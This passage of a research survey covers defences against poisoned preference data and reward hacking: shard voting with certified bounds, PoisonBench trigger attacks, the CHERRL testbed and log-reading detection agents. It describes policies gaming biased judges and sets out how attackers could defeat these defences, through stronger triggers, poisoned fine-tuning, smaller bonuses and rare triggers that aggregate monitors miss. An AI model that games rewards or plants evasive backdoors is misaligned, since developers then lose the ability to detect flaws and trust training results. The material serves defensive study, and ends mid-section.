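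## Twenty separately trained models that vote on each token

A developer who trains with DPO has no reward models to compare, but can still split the preference comparisons and train a separate policy on each part. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) did this with HH-RLHF in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They divided the dataset into 20 shards, trained a language model on each, and had the 20 models vote on each token of every answer. The vote is meant to keep poisoned data from affecting the answer, whether or not anyone detects it.

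DPO adjusts a policy so that, compared with the model it started from, it gives more probability to the preferred answer in each comparison and less to the rejected one. The 20 models are therefore policies and not reward models. When they disagree, they disagree about the next token (a word or a piece of one). The answer grows like this:

1. Each model reads the prompt and the answer so far, and proposes the next token.
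2. The token with the most votes joins the answer.
3. All 20 models continue from the same text, including those that voted for something else.

Ghitu and Wicker tried this with three small models, OLMo (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Qwen 1.5 (4 billion).

### How large a lead has to be

The vote has a mathematical guarantee, which Levine and Feizi (2020) first proved for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. Their method assigns each training item to a shard using a fixed calculation on the item's own content, so adding or removing one item can't move any other item to a different shard. It then trains one model per shard and takes the most common prediction.

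One added or removed item therefore affects one shard, one model and at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst, that a single item can make its model vote for anything. If the leading token has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, the most damaging change moves a vote from the first to the second, which shrinks the lead by two. After $k$ changes the lead is at least

$$V_1 - V_2 - 2k$$

This is positive, and the same token wins, whenever

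$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

A 13–7 vote has a lead of 6, so it survives two changed votes. A unanimous vote has a lead of 20, which is enough for $k = 9$ (which requires 19) but not for $k = 10$ (which requires 21), because ten changed votes could produce a 10–10 tie. Twenty shards can therefore guarantee at most $k = 9$.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the dataset, the split and the training settings. It also doesn't require clean data. If an attacker added at most nine of the comparisons in a dataset, and the 20 models vote unanimously for a token, they would have chosen the same token without the additions.

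An edited comparison can count as two changes, because the edit removes the old version from one shard and may put the new version in another. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four edits. Levine and Feizi avoid this for label flips by ignoring labels when they assign items to shards, so each flip affects only one shard.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker call a token stable if no attacker with $k$ changes could replace it with another token. They focused especially on the first token of each answer because jailbreaks often work by changing the opening from a refusal to something like "Sure". The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which they could guarantee that the first token was stable.

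| Model | Voting method | k=1 | k=3 | k=5 | k=7 | k=9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Plain | 94.6 | 83.2 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| OLMo 1B | Run-off | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 85.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Plain | 86.3 | 66.2 | 45.2 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Run-off | 100 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Plain | 91.8 | 79.7 | 67.4 | 50.2 | 22.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Run-off | 100 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 80.1 | 53.9 |

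In a plain vote, $k = 9$ requires unanimity, so the last column implies that the 20 Gemma models all chose the same first token for only about one prompt in ten. The run-off method, from *Run-Off Election* (2023), adds a second round between the two leading tokens. Models that chose another token then vote for one of these two, which usually widens the lead.

Longer passages are harder to guarantee. The guarantee for the fifth token holds only if the first four are unchanged, so a passage is only as secure as its least secure token. With plain voting, the guarantee covered an average of about six tokens from the start of a passage at $k = 1$ and half a token or less at $k = 9$.

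Stability is often a stronger guarantee than a developer needs, since an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be just as safe. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define a second property, validity, which means that an attacker with $k$ changes could not make the vote produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes the attacker would need to redirect. It assumes the most efficient attack, which takes votes from the leading token until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on.

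Suppose the votes for the first token are 12 for "Sorry", 5 for "I", 3 for "You" and none for "Sure". The lead is 7, so stability holds for up to three changed votes. A fourth could make "I" win by 9 votes to 8. The attacker would have to move at least six votes from "Sorry" to "Sure" to make "Sure" win, and six would produce a 6–6 tie that might break either way. Validity against "Sure" therefore holds for up to five changes.

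The harmful phrases in the experiments came from the less safe answers in HH-RLHF. At $k = 5$, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that the first token of the harmful phrase would not win the vote for 96% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model. At $k = 9$, the guaranteed share fell to between 26% and 55% against an attacker targeting a single prompt. It was between 93% and 99% when the attacker had to use the same nine changes against a batch of 100 prompts at once.

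To use validity, a developer has to list the unwanted outputs beforehand. That is feasible for a brand name or a bank transfer, but not for an attitude, which can be expressed in too many ways to list. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, for example, the poisoned pairs taught models to express a negative view of AI.

### Testing the vote with PoisonBench

For a practical test, Ghitu and Wicker used an attack from PoisonBench, Fu and colleagues' benchmark for comparing how easily poisoned preference data corrupts different models. One kind of PoisonBench attack reverses labels so that a model becomes less helpful or less truthful when the prompt contains a trigger. Ghitu and Wicker used the other kind, which makes a model mention a particular name. GPT-4o-mini slightly rewrites the preferred answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the attacker adds the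 trigger "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt. Attack success is the percentage of answers that mention the name when the trigger is present, minus the percentage for a model trained on clean data.

Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the name Tesla, the fitted line was

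$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison rate. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. The line gives 0.25% at a poison rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. It can't continue much further, since it passes 100% at a poison rate of about 5.2%.

In the line Fu and colleagues fitted for this model and name, a poison rate of 0.1% raises the mention rate only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This seems at odds with their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. The fit was looser for some of the six pairs of model and name, with the line explaining between 71% and 99% of the variation.

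Ghitu and Wicker used a poison rate of 10%, far above the 3% in Fu and colleagues' main experiments. The table compares attack success against one model trained on the full dataset with attack success against the vote. The results are from the higher of two sampling temperatures, which makes the models' word choices more varied.

| Model | Name | One model (%) | Vote of 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
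| OLMo 1B | Immigration | 15.7 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 1B | Trump | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| OLMo 1B | Starbucks | 37.1 | 3.0 |
| OLMo 1B | Tesla | 48.9 | 5.73 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Immigration | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Trump | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Starbucks | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tesla | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Immigration | 40.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Trump | 32.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | Starbucks | 11.9 | 0.2 |
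| Qwen 1.5 4B | Tesla | 31.1 | 1.9 |

The vote reduced attack success in every case. Its worst result was for OLMo and Tesla, where success fell from 48.9% to 5.73%. A monitor that counted names would probably have detected that attack in the single poisoned OLMo model, whose rate of mentioning Tesla differed from the clean model's by 26 percentage points even without the trigger. For the vote, the difference was 6.4 points.

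### Why the vote worked far beyond its guarantee

HH-RLHF has 160,800 training comparisons, so a 10% poison rate means about 16,000 poisoned ones. The guarantee covers at most nine changes, so it doesn't apply here. Random splitting spreads poison evenly, so each shard would have contained about 800 poisoned comparisons out of 8,000, and all 20 models learned from poisoned data. The success of the vote therefore needs another explanation.

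The guarantee is very cautious because it assumes that one changed item can change a model's vote, when in practice it usually takes many. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many label flips each model can withstand. On a standard set of small images, 10 shards with the new calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more flips for the median image than 1,000 shards with the old assumption. The main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, so the method is not ready for language models.

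But the guarantee being conservative doesn't explain why splitting helps when every shard has the same share of poison as the full dataset. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied this with image classifiers. To make a black square act as a trigger, they added it to some training images and gave all of those images the same false label. They then compared one model with a vote of 16 models.

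| Size of the square | Poison rate | Attack success, one model (%) | Attack success, vote of 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 0.1% | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| One pixel | 0.3% | 80.9 | 2.1 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.0025% | 70.3 | 22.5 |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 0.1% | 99.5 | 99.0 |

A model needs many examples to learn that a single black pixel matters. Each shard has the same proportion of poisoned images as the full dataset but only a sixteenth as many, so the models trained on shards learn the pattern poorly. The large square is so easy to learn that about 80 examples per shard were enough, which made the vote useless.

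The same thing may have happened with the language models, but Ghitu and Wicker did not report attack success for individual shard models. To keep the total amount of training equal, they trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each shard model for 250. Every model spent its first 100 steps warming up at a reduced learning rate, which was 2% of the single model's training but 40% of each shard model's. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the shard models learning less of everything, rather than from the vote.

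The vote itself probably contributed too, although this is an inference and not something the experiment isolated. Suppose each of the 20 models independently proposes a poisoned token with the same probability. The chance that at least 11 of them propose it is:

| Each model proposes the token | At least 11 of 20 propose it |
|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.06% |
| 30% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 60% | 76% |
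| 70% | 95% |

A majority vote amplifies behaviour that each model shows more than half the time and suppresses anything rarer. It should suppress a brand name even more strongly, because the models have to propose the name at the same place in the answer. If a poisoned model names Tesla in half its answers, and the name is equally likely to begin at any of 50 places, the chance at each place is only about 1.4%, so eleven models, a majority of the twenty, would almost never propose it together.

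A token can win with less than half the votes, however, because it needs only more than any other token. A brand name with seven votes could win if the remaining models split among several wordings. Real models' votes also aren't independent, since the models share a pretrained model and much of what they learn.

### Where a stronger attack might succeed

The attack in this test was not adapted to the vote, and Fu and colleagues' results suggest easy ways to strengthen the attack. The trigger "What do you think?" is fairly weak. At a 3% poison rate, it succeeded 5.6% of the time for Llama 3 and Tesla, compared with 96.6% for the trigger "SUDO". If a better trigger worked that often on each of the 20 shard models, the vote would let the name through almost every time. An attacker could also write the poison so that the name always appears in the same opening sentence, which would make the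 models' votes coincide.

An attacker could also poison the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. In PoisonBench, the same attack at that stage raised the average success rate on Phi-2, a small model, from 3.6% to 86.4%. On the two larger models tested, the success rate exceeded 95%. All 20 voters start from the same fine-tuned model, so they would all inherit the poison. A guarantee that covers only changes to the preference data would not apply.

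### The cost in speed and accuracy

Splitting the data adds little computation to training, but all 20 models must then vote on every token. Ghitu and Wicker measured the delay in a separate experiment, where they used supervised fine-tuning to teach 1-billion-parameter models to choose the right software tool for a request. They trained one model on each of 500 shards, with 100 examples per shard. Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. At that rate, 20 models would take about 6 seconds. Running them in parallel removes the delay but requires much more hardware.

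They also tried adapting only the last three layers of each model, so the models could share the computation for the earlier layers. This made responses up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median guarantee fell from 249 changes to 163. Voting on whole five-token phrases gave similar guarantees for validity with about a fifth of the computing. With much longer phrases, the models would seldom produce exactly the same wording, so the leads would shrink.

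Smaller training sets can reduce accuracy severely. In Wang and Feizi's experiments on sorting images into 1,000 categories, accuracy was 52.5% for one model and 18.3% for a vote of 16. Levine and Feizi's results suggest that a shared starting point helps a lot. On a simpler image task, a vote of 50 models trained from scratch reached 70.2% accuracy. When the models started from features learned from all the images without labels, a vote of 50 reached 90.9%, and even a vote of 1,000 reached 89.0%. A pretrained language model offers a similar starting point.

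It is unclear how much accuracy the language models lost. The 67% in the tool experiment compares with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, but Ghitu and Wicker did not report a result for a single model trained on all the data. They also did not measure the quality of the answers from the 20 models trained on preferences. They observed that the later parts of answers tended to turn into stock phrases and refusals, more so when each shard had little data. This raised the stability figures, but users might not like it.

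### A narrow vote as an alarm

The winning token's lead in each vote also measures how much the models disagree. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate one use for this measure with an assistant about to transfer money. The display shows how many training items an attacker would have to change to alter each part of the instruction, and marks insecure details in red so that the user checks them. They did not evaluate this as a detector and reported no detection rate or false-positive rate. Attack success tests prevention, because it measures how often the name got through.

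The stability results give a rough idea of the false alarm rate. With plain voting, the first token's lead was too small to survive even one change for 5% of prompts with OLMo, 8% with Qwen and 14% with Gemma, although nothing had been deliberately poisoned. An alarm that checked every token would go off far more often, since the first such narrow vote came after about six tokens on average. Most narrow votes occur because a sentence can continue in several good ways.

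A small lead is also an unreliable sign of poison, because the lead is small only when the models are almost evenly divided. If two of the 20 models propose "Tesla" and the rest agree on another word, the lead is 16 and there is no alarm. The lead is also 16 if 18 models propose "Tesla" and the other two agree on another word, so the poisoned token wins without an alarm.

The losing votes could be more informative. If four of the 20 models keep proposing "Tesla" in answers about train journeys, something is wrong with what those four learned. A developer who had split the data by supplier could then see which suppliers the four models had in common. The trigger would still have to appear in the monitored prompts, although a similar phrase might be enough. In PoisonBench, after an attack on helpfulness, the trigger "What do you think?" lowered Llama 3's helpfulness score by 48 points. "What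 are your thoughts?", which was not used as a trigger in the training data, lowered it by 19. To use this evidence, the developer has to store the individual votes, because a successful vote removes "Tesla" from the finished text.

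## Finding the step at which a run begins to exploit a planted bias

Voting and ensembles both require several models. A developer with a single reward signal can still follow a training run step by step and look for the point where the policy starts to earn reward from a flaw. The developer usually can't check the answer, because nobody knows the true quality of the outputs or when the exploitation began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a testbed that measures both well enough to score a detector.

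### A judge with a known flaw

CHERRL has no trained reward model. It uses rubric-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, the rubric. This score, between 0 and 1, is the clean reward. A second judge looks for one favoured feature and returns $b = 1$ if it finds the feature and $b = 0$ otherwise. The policy trains on the sum

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

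In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so adding the feature paid as much as improving an answer from 0.3 to 0.8.

The four features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. On medical questions, for example, the favoured words were closing phrases such as "feel free", and the self-praise was a remark at the end about how well the answer met the user's needs. The team tried each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct (prompts with detailed instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), for eight settings in total. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the policy write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

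Exploiting a bonus made the policy worse at its task. On a separate test of instruction following, the policy trained on VerInstruct with only the clean reward scored 33.3, while the three that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3. General benchmarks revealed the problem less consistently. On WritingBench, a test of writing, the three policies scored 3.9 or 4.0 and the clean one scored 4.4. On Arena-Hard, which compares answers to difficult user questions, the policy that exploited the format bonus scored 7.0 and the clean one scored 8.5. The self-praising policy scored 10.5, perhaps because the AI judge also gives self-praise higher scores.

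### Why a bonus can stand in for poison

The policy receives only the total reward, so it should respond in much the same way whether the extra 0.5 comes from a second judge or from a reward model that learned it from flipped labels. Earlier sections described poison as a shift added to the score that clean data would have produced. CHERRL adds such a shift, and the experimenters know its size and target.

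A real poisoned reward model would learn its preference from examples, so its bonus, unlike CHERRL's, would be larger for some phrasings than for others and might spread to similar content, as the preference for Coca Cola spread to Pepsi in Best-of-Venom. The bonus might also be much smaller than half the scoring range. CHERRL's bonus applies to every prompt, but an attacker can make the poison depend on a trigger. The four features were not chosen to escape detection, so the results don't show whether detection would work against an adaptive attacker.

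### Two curves and a rule for the onset

The reward gap is the average difference between the biased and the clean reward over the $N_t$ answers sampled at step $t$:

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\big(J_{\text{biased}}(i) - J_{\text{clean}}(i)\big)$$

Since the two rewards differ only by the bonus, $G(t)$ equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus. The clean judge's mistakes cancel out of the gap, which helps because the judge only approximates quality. When two authors scored a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095.

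Shortcut prevalence, $M(t)$, is the percentage of high-scoring answers that contain the favoured feature, according to fixed text-matching rules. An answer counts as high-scoring if its biased reward is at least 0.99. The analysis excludes steps with fewer than 20 such answers.

That cut-off makes prevalence rise early. An answer with the feature needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach it, compared with 0.99 for an answer without the feature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have the feature, and half of those reach the cut-off, but only a tenth of the other 900 do. Then 50 of the 140 answers that reach the cut-off have the feature, so prevalence is 36%, although only 10% of all answers have the feature. The reward gap in this example is just 0.05.

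The onset rule requires both curves to be high at once:

1. Smooth each curve by averaging it over five neighbouring steps.
2. Choose a threshold for the gap (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and one for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% or 30%).
3. Find the earliest step at which both smoothed curves reach their thresholds.
4. Repeat this for all 12 pairs of thresholds, and take the most common step as the onset. If there is a tie, take the earlier step.

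The earliest and latest of the 12 results form an interval around the onset. A narrow interval means that exploitation rose abruptly, so the choice of threshold hardly matters.

This rule can be used to evaluate detectors but not as a detector, since it requires the clean reward and a list of the favoured phrases. Outside a testbed, a developer could replace the clean reward with other judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against one AI judge and evaluated them with three stronger ones from different model families. As with any ensemble, this works only for flaws that the other judges don't share.

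### When exploitation began

Six of the eight settings led to exploitation, and the onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478.

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
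| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – | – |

The odds ratio in the last column measures how often the feature accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. If $p_s$ is the share of successful answers that contain the feature (those with a clean score above 0.5) and $p_f$ is the share of unsuccessful ones, then

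$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_s/(1-p_s)}{p_f/(1-p_f)}$$

If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds ratio is about 0.54. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature with a high odds ratio spreads early because the policy learns it while learning to answer well. A feature with a low ratio competes with good answers, so the policy takes longer to learn to exploit the reward for it.

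Within each dataset, features with higher odds ratios had earlier onsets, but there are only three points per dataset and the pattern does not hold across datasets. The favoured words had a higher odds ratio on VerInstruct than on HealthBench, but a later onset. The team also repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both bonus sizes, the VerInstruct format setting had a higher odds ratio than the HealthBench word setting, yet its onset came about 180 to 190 steps later. These results don't support the team's claim that the relationship held. The odds ratio also varies with the number of steps used to calculate it. Using 30 steps instead of 60 raised it from 0.86 to 1.01 for the VerInstruct format and lowered it from 0.91 to 0.78 for the HealthBench words. A developer could not use the odds ratio to predict when exploitation will begin.

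The size of the bonus had a clearer effect. For the HealthBench words, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. An attacker who uses a smaller bonus therefore delays the onset, which may then fall beyond the end of a short run.

After the onset, the feature usually spread fast. With the 0.5 bonus, the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The format on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus, probably because Qwen3-4B has difficulty producing it. When prompted for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. The onset of such a slow rise is harder to date, and the interval for the format is wide, from step 301 to step 443.

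### Rare features may only be late

Wang and colleagues think the policy did not exploit the remaining two settings because the features were too rare. Warm closing phrases are unusual in answers to technical instructions, as are rigid formats in medical advice. GRPO can reinforce a feature only if some answers in a group contain it, so the policy had little chance to learn that these two were rewarded. They expect that longer training would have led to exploitation.

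A simpler experiment makes that plausible. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. The table shows how long each word took to appear in half of the stories.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
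| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

At first, only about one story in every five batches of 128 would have contained "Tuesday", but by step 100, when the run ended, 47.7% of the stories did. A developer who had stopped at step 50 might have concluded that the reward was sound. A finished run that shows no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the reward is not poisoned, especially if someone later uses the same reward for a longer run.

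### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent to find onsets without using the clean reward. The agent is a language model with tools for searching and analysing a training log. For each answer, it receives the training step, the prompt, the answer, the biased score and the rubric. It doesn't receive the clean score, the bonus or the list of favoured features.

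The agent typically compares answers from early and late in the run, guesses what has changed, and measures how often the suspected feature appears at a range of steps. It then narrows the search to the steps where the feature becomes common, checks the high-scoring answers there, and reports an onset step with the evidence for it. If these checks don't support any suspicion, it can finish without an alert.

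The team compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which received the same log and could write its own analysis programs. They also tested two fixed monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's written reasoning, but could not choose other steps or run calculations. One monitor also received the scores. The table gives the distance between the onset each detector reported and the onset given by the onset rule, averaged over the runs in which that detector raised an alert.

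| Detector | Runs with an alert | Average error (steps) | Largest error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 | 82 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 | 84 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 | 104 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 | 136 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 | 180 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 | 302 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 | 146 |
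| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 100 | 188 |

These errors are small enough to show that the agents found real information in the logs, since a detector that named the same step for every run would have an average error of at least 161 steps. The fixed monitors do less well by this standard. On the three runs in which they raised an alert, the monitor with scores had an average error of 100 steps, not much better than the 121 steps from always naming step 301.

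The fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs and none of the VerInstruct ones. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more looks harmless in any single medical answer, and becomes suspicious only when someone notices that it was rare at the start of training and has since become widespread. The fixed monitor without scores also reported very different onsets when the test was repeated. On the four runs used to measure this, its onsets had a typical spread (the square root of the average variance) of about 164 steps, compared with 8 for the detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus.

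The ranking of the agents is less certain than it appears in the table. The detection agent and one version of Claude Code used the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the difference between them should reflect the agent's special tools and procedure. The detection agent's total error over the six runs was 78 steps lower. But it was 88 steps closer on the VerInstruct word run, so it was slightly worse on the other five combined. The ranking also depends heavily on the slow format run, which accounts for 82 of the detection agent's 120 steps of total error and 180 of the 274 for Claude Code with Opus. The detection agent's answer for that run, step 383, was well inside the interval.

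An agent can also identify when exploitation begins but misidentify the behavior. With the larger Qwen model, the detection agent estimated the start of the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but called it a formatting template. A developer who acted on that label would look for the wrong flaw in the reward.

The agent analysed each run after it had ended, so it could use late answers, where the feature was obvious, to work out what to look for in earlier ones. A live monitor at step 91 would not have those late answers. Wang and colleagues did not test how many steps after the onset their agent would need to raise an alarm.

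### No test on clean runs

All six runs in the comparison contain exploitation, so a program that always raised an alert would also score six out of six in the second column of the table. That column therefore gives little evidence of how well the agents distinguish exploited runs from sound ones. The appendices report the detectors' costs, their variability and the effect of limiting their tool use, but they give no false-alarm rate because the team did not run the detectors on any clean runs.

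The policy did not exploit the bonus in two of the eight settings, and the team had also trained a policy on each dataset with no bonus. It could have checked for false alarms on these four runs. That would have been only a start, because zero false alarms in four clean runs is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 53%.

False alarms are a real risk because every training run changes the policy's style. Answers may become longer, use more headings or end more politely, and some of these changes are improvements. An agent looking for a feature that became more common and earned high scores will probably find one even in a healthy run. Some mechanisms the detectors reported, such as "length optimization" and "markdown formatting optimization", would fit many healthy runs.

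*Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, did include control models. The researchers tried to predict which kinds of cheating a coding model would learn by estimating how likely each kind was while it was still rare. To get these estimates, they started the model's reasoning with text from a copy they had trained to cheat, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to produce that text by itself. The trend in these estimates over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated 6 cases in which cheating emerged from 10 in which it did not.

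The researchers warn that this task was too easy. Eight of the 10 negative cases came from models that had never trained on cheating, so the method mostly had to recognise which models had trained on it. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The method also requires examples of the cheating, which a developer looking for unknown poison would not have.

### How much the onset varies without an attacker

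CHERRL's onsets come from one run per setting. The intervals around them reflect only the choice of thresholds, not how far the onset would move in another run with a different random seed. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured that variation with 325 runs of 33 training recipes. A recipe is the starting model, the order of the prompts, and settings such as the learning rate.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters to solve programming problems in an environment with a deliberate loophole. In most of the runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, so the policy could write its own lenient version and earn full reward. In the others, the policy could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the prompt's examples. Deng and colleagues defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled solutions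 exploited the loophole. This is a later stage than CHERRL's onset, which requires only about a fifth of the answers to earn the bonus.

The researchers trained ten runs for each of eight recipes with the larger model. They repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The medians differed by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe, which saved the prompts that were easiest to exploit until last. The average would be higher without the low-learning-rate recipe, whose difference was exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached the threshold. The researchers recorded the final step as the onset for any run that didn't reach it.

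Single runs must vary even more than medians of five. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 23.5% between medians implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 39% of the typical onset. Suppose that exploitation of a known loophole usually begins at step 200, and a developer treats an onset at least 25% earlier as a sign of tampering. That rule would flag about a quarter of untampered runs. To cut the false-positive rate to 5%, the developer would have to flag only onsets before about step 72.

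The same variation affects how to interpret CHERRL's results. Self-praise began hundreds of steps later than a warm tone on HealthBench, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. But the tone and word onsets on HealthBench, at steps 68 and 91, could easily occur in the opposite order in another pair of runs, and the supposed relationship with the odds ratio depends partly on that order.

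If an alarm is based on past runs, those runs also have to share a training recipe with the run being monitored. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, sampling more solutions per prompt led to earlier onsets, and some prompt orders made the onset almost twice as late as ordinary orders did. A higher rate of exploitation before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

Training ten runs of every recipe to learn what is normal would be very expensive. SimHack is a simulator that estimates it from cheaper runs. For each prompt, it keeps the probabilities $S$ of three outcomes: a correct solution, an exploit, or anything else. At each step, it draws a batch of outcomes $B_t$ from those probabilities and updates them with

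$$S_{t+1} \propto a(B_t)\odot S_t + c(B_t)$$

The factor $a$ strengthens or weakens the existing tendencies, and $c$ lets an exploit on one prompt make exploits on other prompts more likely. Deng and colleagues fitted both to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated 100 runs of each recipe for the larger one. Their predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, about half the difference between two groups of five real runs.

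A developer could compare a suspicious run with this simulated range instead of a single expected step. SimHack used the simulations to choose safer recipes and did not test them as an alarm. The method also needs a reliable way to label each output as an exploit or not, which a developer lacks in a poisoning case.

### Why total reward is a poor alarm

The total reward is the only curve that every developer has, and it should rise in any run that works. In CHERRL, when a fifth of the answers earn the bonus, the average reward is only 0.10 higher than the clean score. Ordinary learning could raise the reward by the same amount, so the curve doesn't show whether a rise came from the bonus or from better answers.

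Exploitation can also leave the total reward unchanged. If 40% of the answers start earning the bonus while the average clean score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the total stays at 0.6. Prime Intellect observed this kind of competition between rewards in tests that secretly rewarded the word "silver" alongside a visible writing task. The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the policy to make any progress on, reaching half of the answers at step 38. When the task allowed gradual improvement, the word took 58 to 77 steps to reach half. A run whose official score has stopped improving therefore deserves a closer look, even if the total reward looks normal.

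Adding scores to CHERRL's fixed monitor did not help either. The monitor missed the same three runs, and its average error on the other three rose from 72 to 100 steps. The scores seem useful mainly to a detector that can relate them to what the answers contain.

### A rare trigger in the average

Both of CHERRL's curves average over all prompts, which works because the bonus is available on all of them. Suppose instead that the bonus applies only to the 5% of training prompts that contain a trigger, and that the policy has learned to earn it every time. The reward gap is then $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$, less than a third of the lowest threshold, so the onset rule would not detect the exploitation even if the clean reward were fully known.

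In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, a poison rate of 5% was enough for the attack to reach the final policy. Answers to prompts without the trigger kept the same average reward as the poison rate increased, so a check on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no significant deviation in the overall reward curve with about 2% poison in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers.

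Shortcut prevalence can be more sensitive because it counts only high-scoring answers. If all the triggered answers reach the cut-off but only a tenth of the others do, prevalence is about 34%, above all four thresholds. If half of the others reach it, prevalence is only about 10%, below all four. The measure therefore becomes less sensitive as the policy improves at its ordinary task. Developers can use it only if they know which feature to count.

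Calculating the curves separately for different groups of prompts would make the trigger stand out. In this example, the reward gap among triggered prompts is 0.5, the largest it can be. But it is hard to find that group among thousands of possible ones without knowing the trigger.

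## Tying a reward gain to particular content

A developer who doesn't know which content raises the reward can start by listing everything that became more common during training, although only some of it will have raised the reward.

### Listing what grew during training

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made such a list for a model learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They trained Qwen3-235B with GRPO in two runs of 25 steps each. The policy improved in one run and stopped improving in the other. The training cost about $30,000 and produced 6,400 games.

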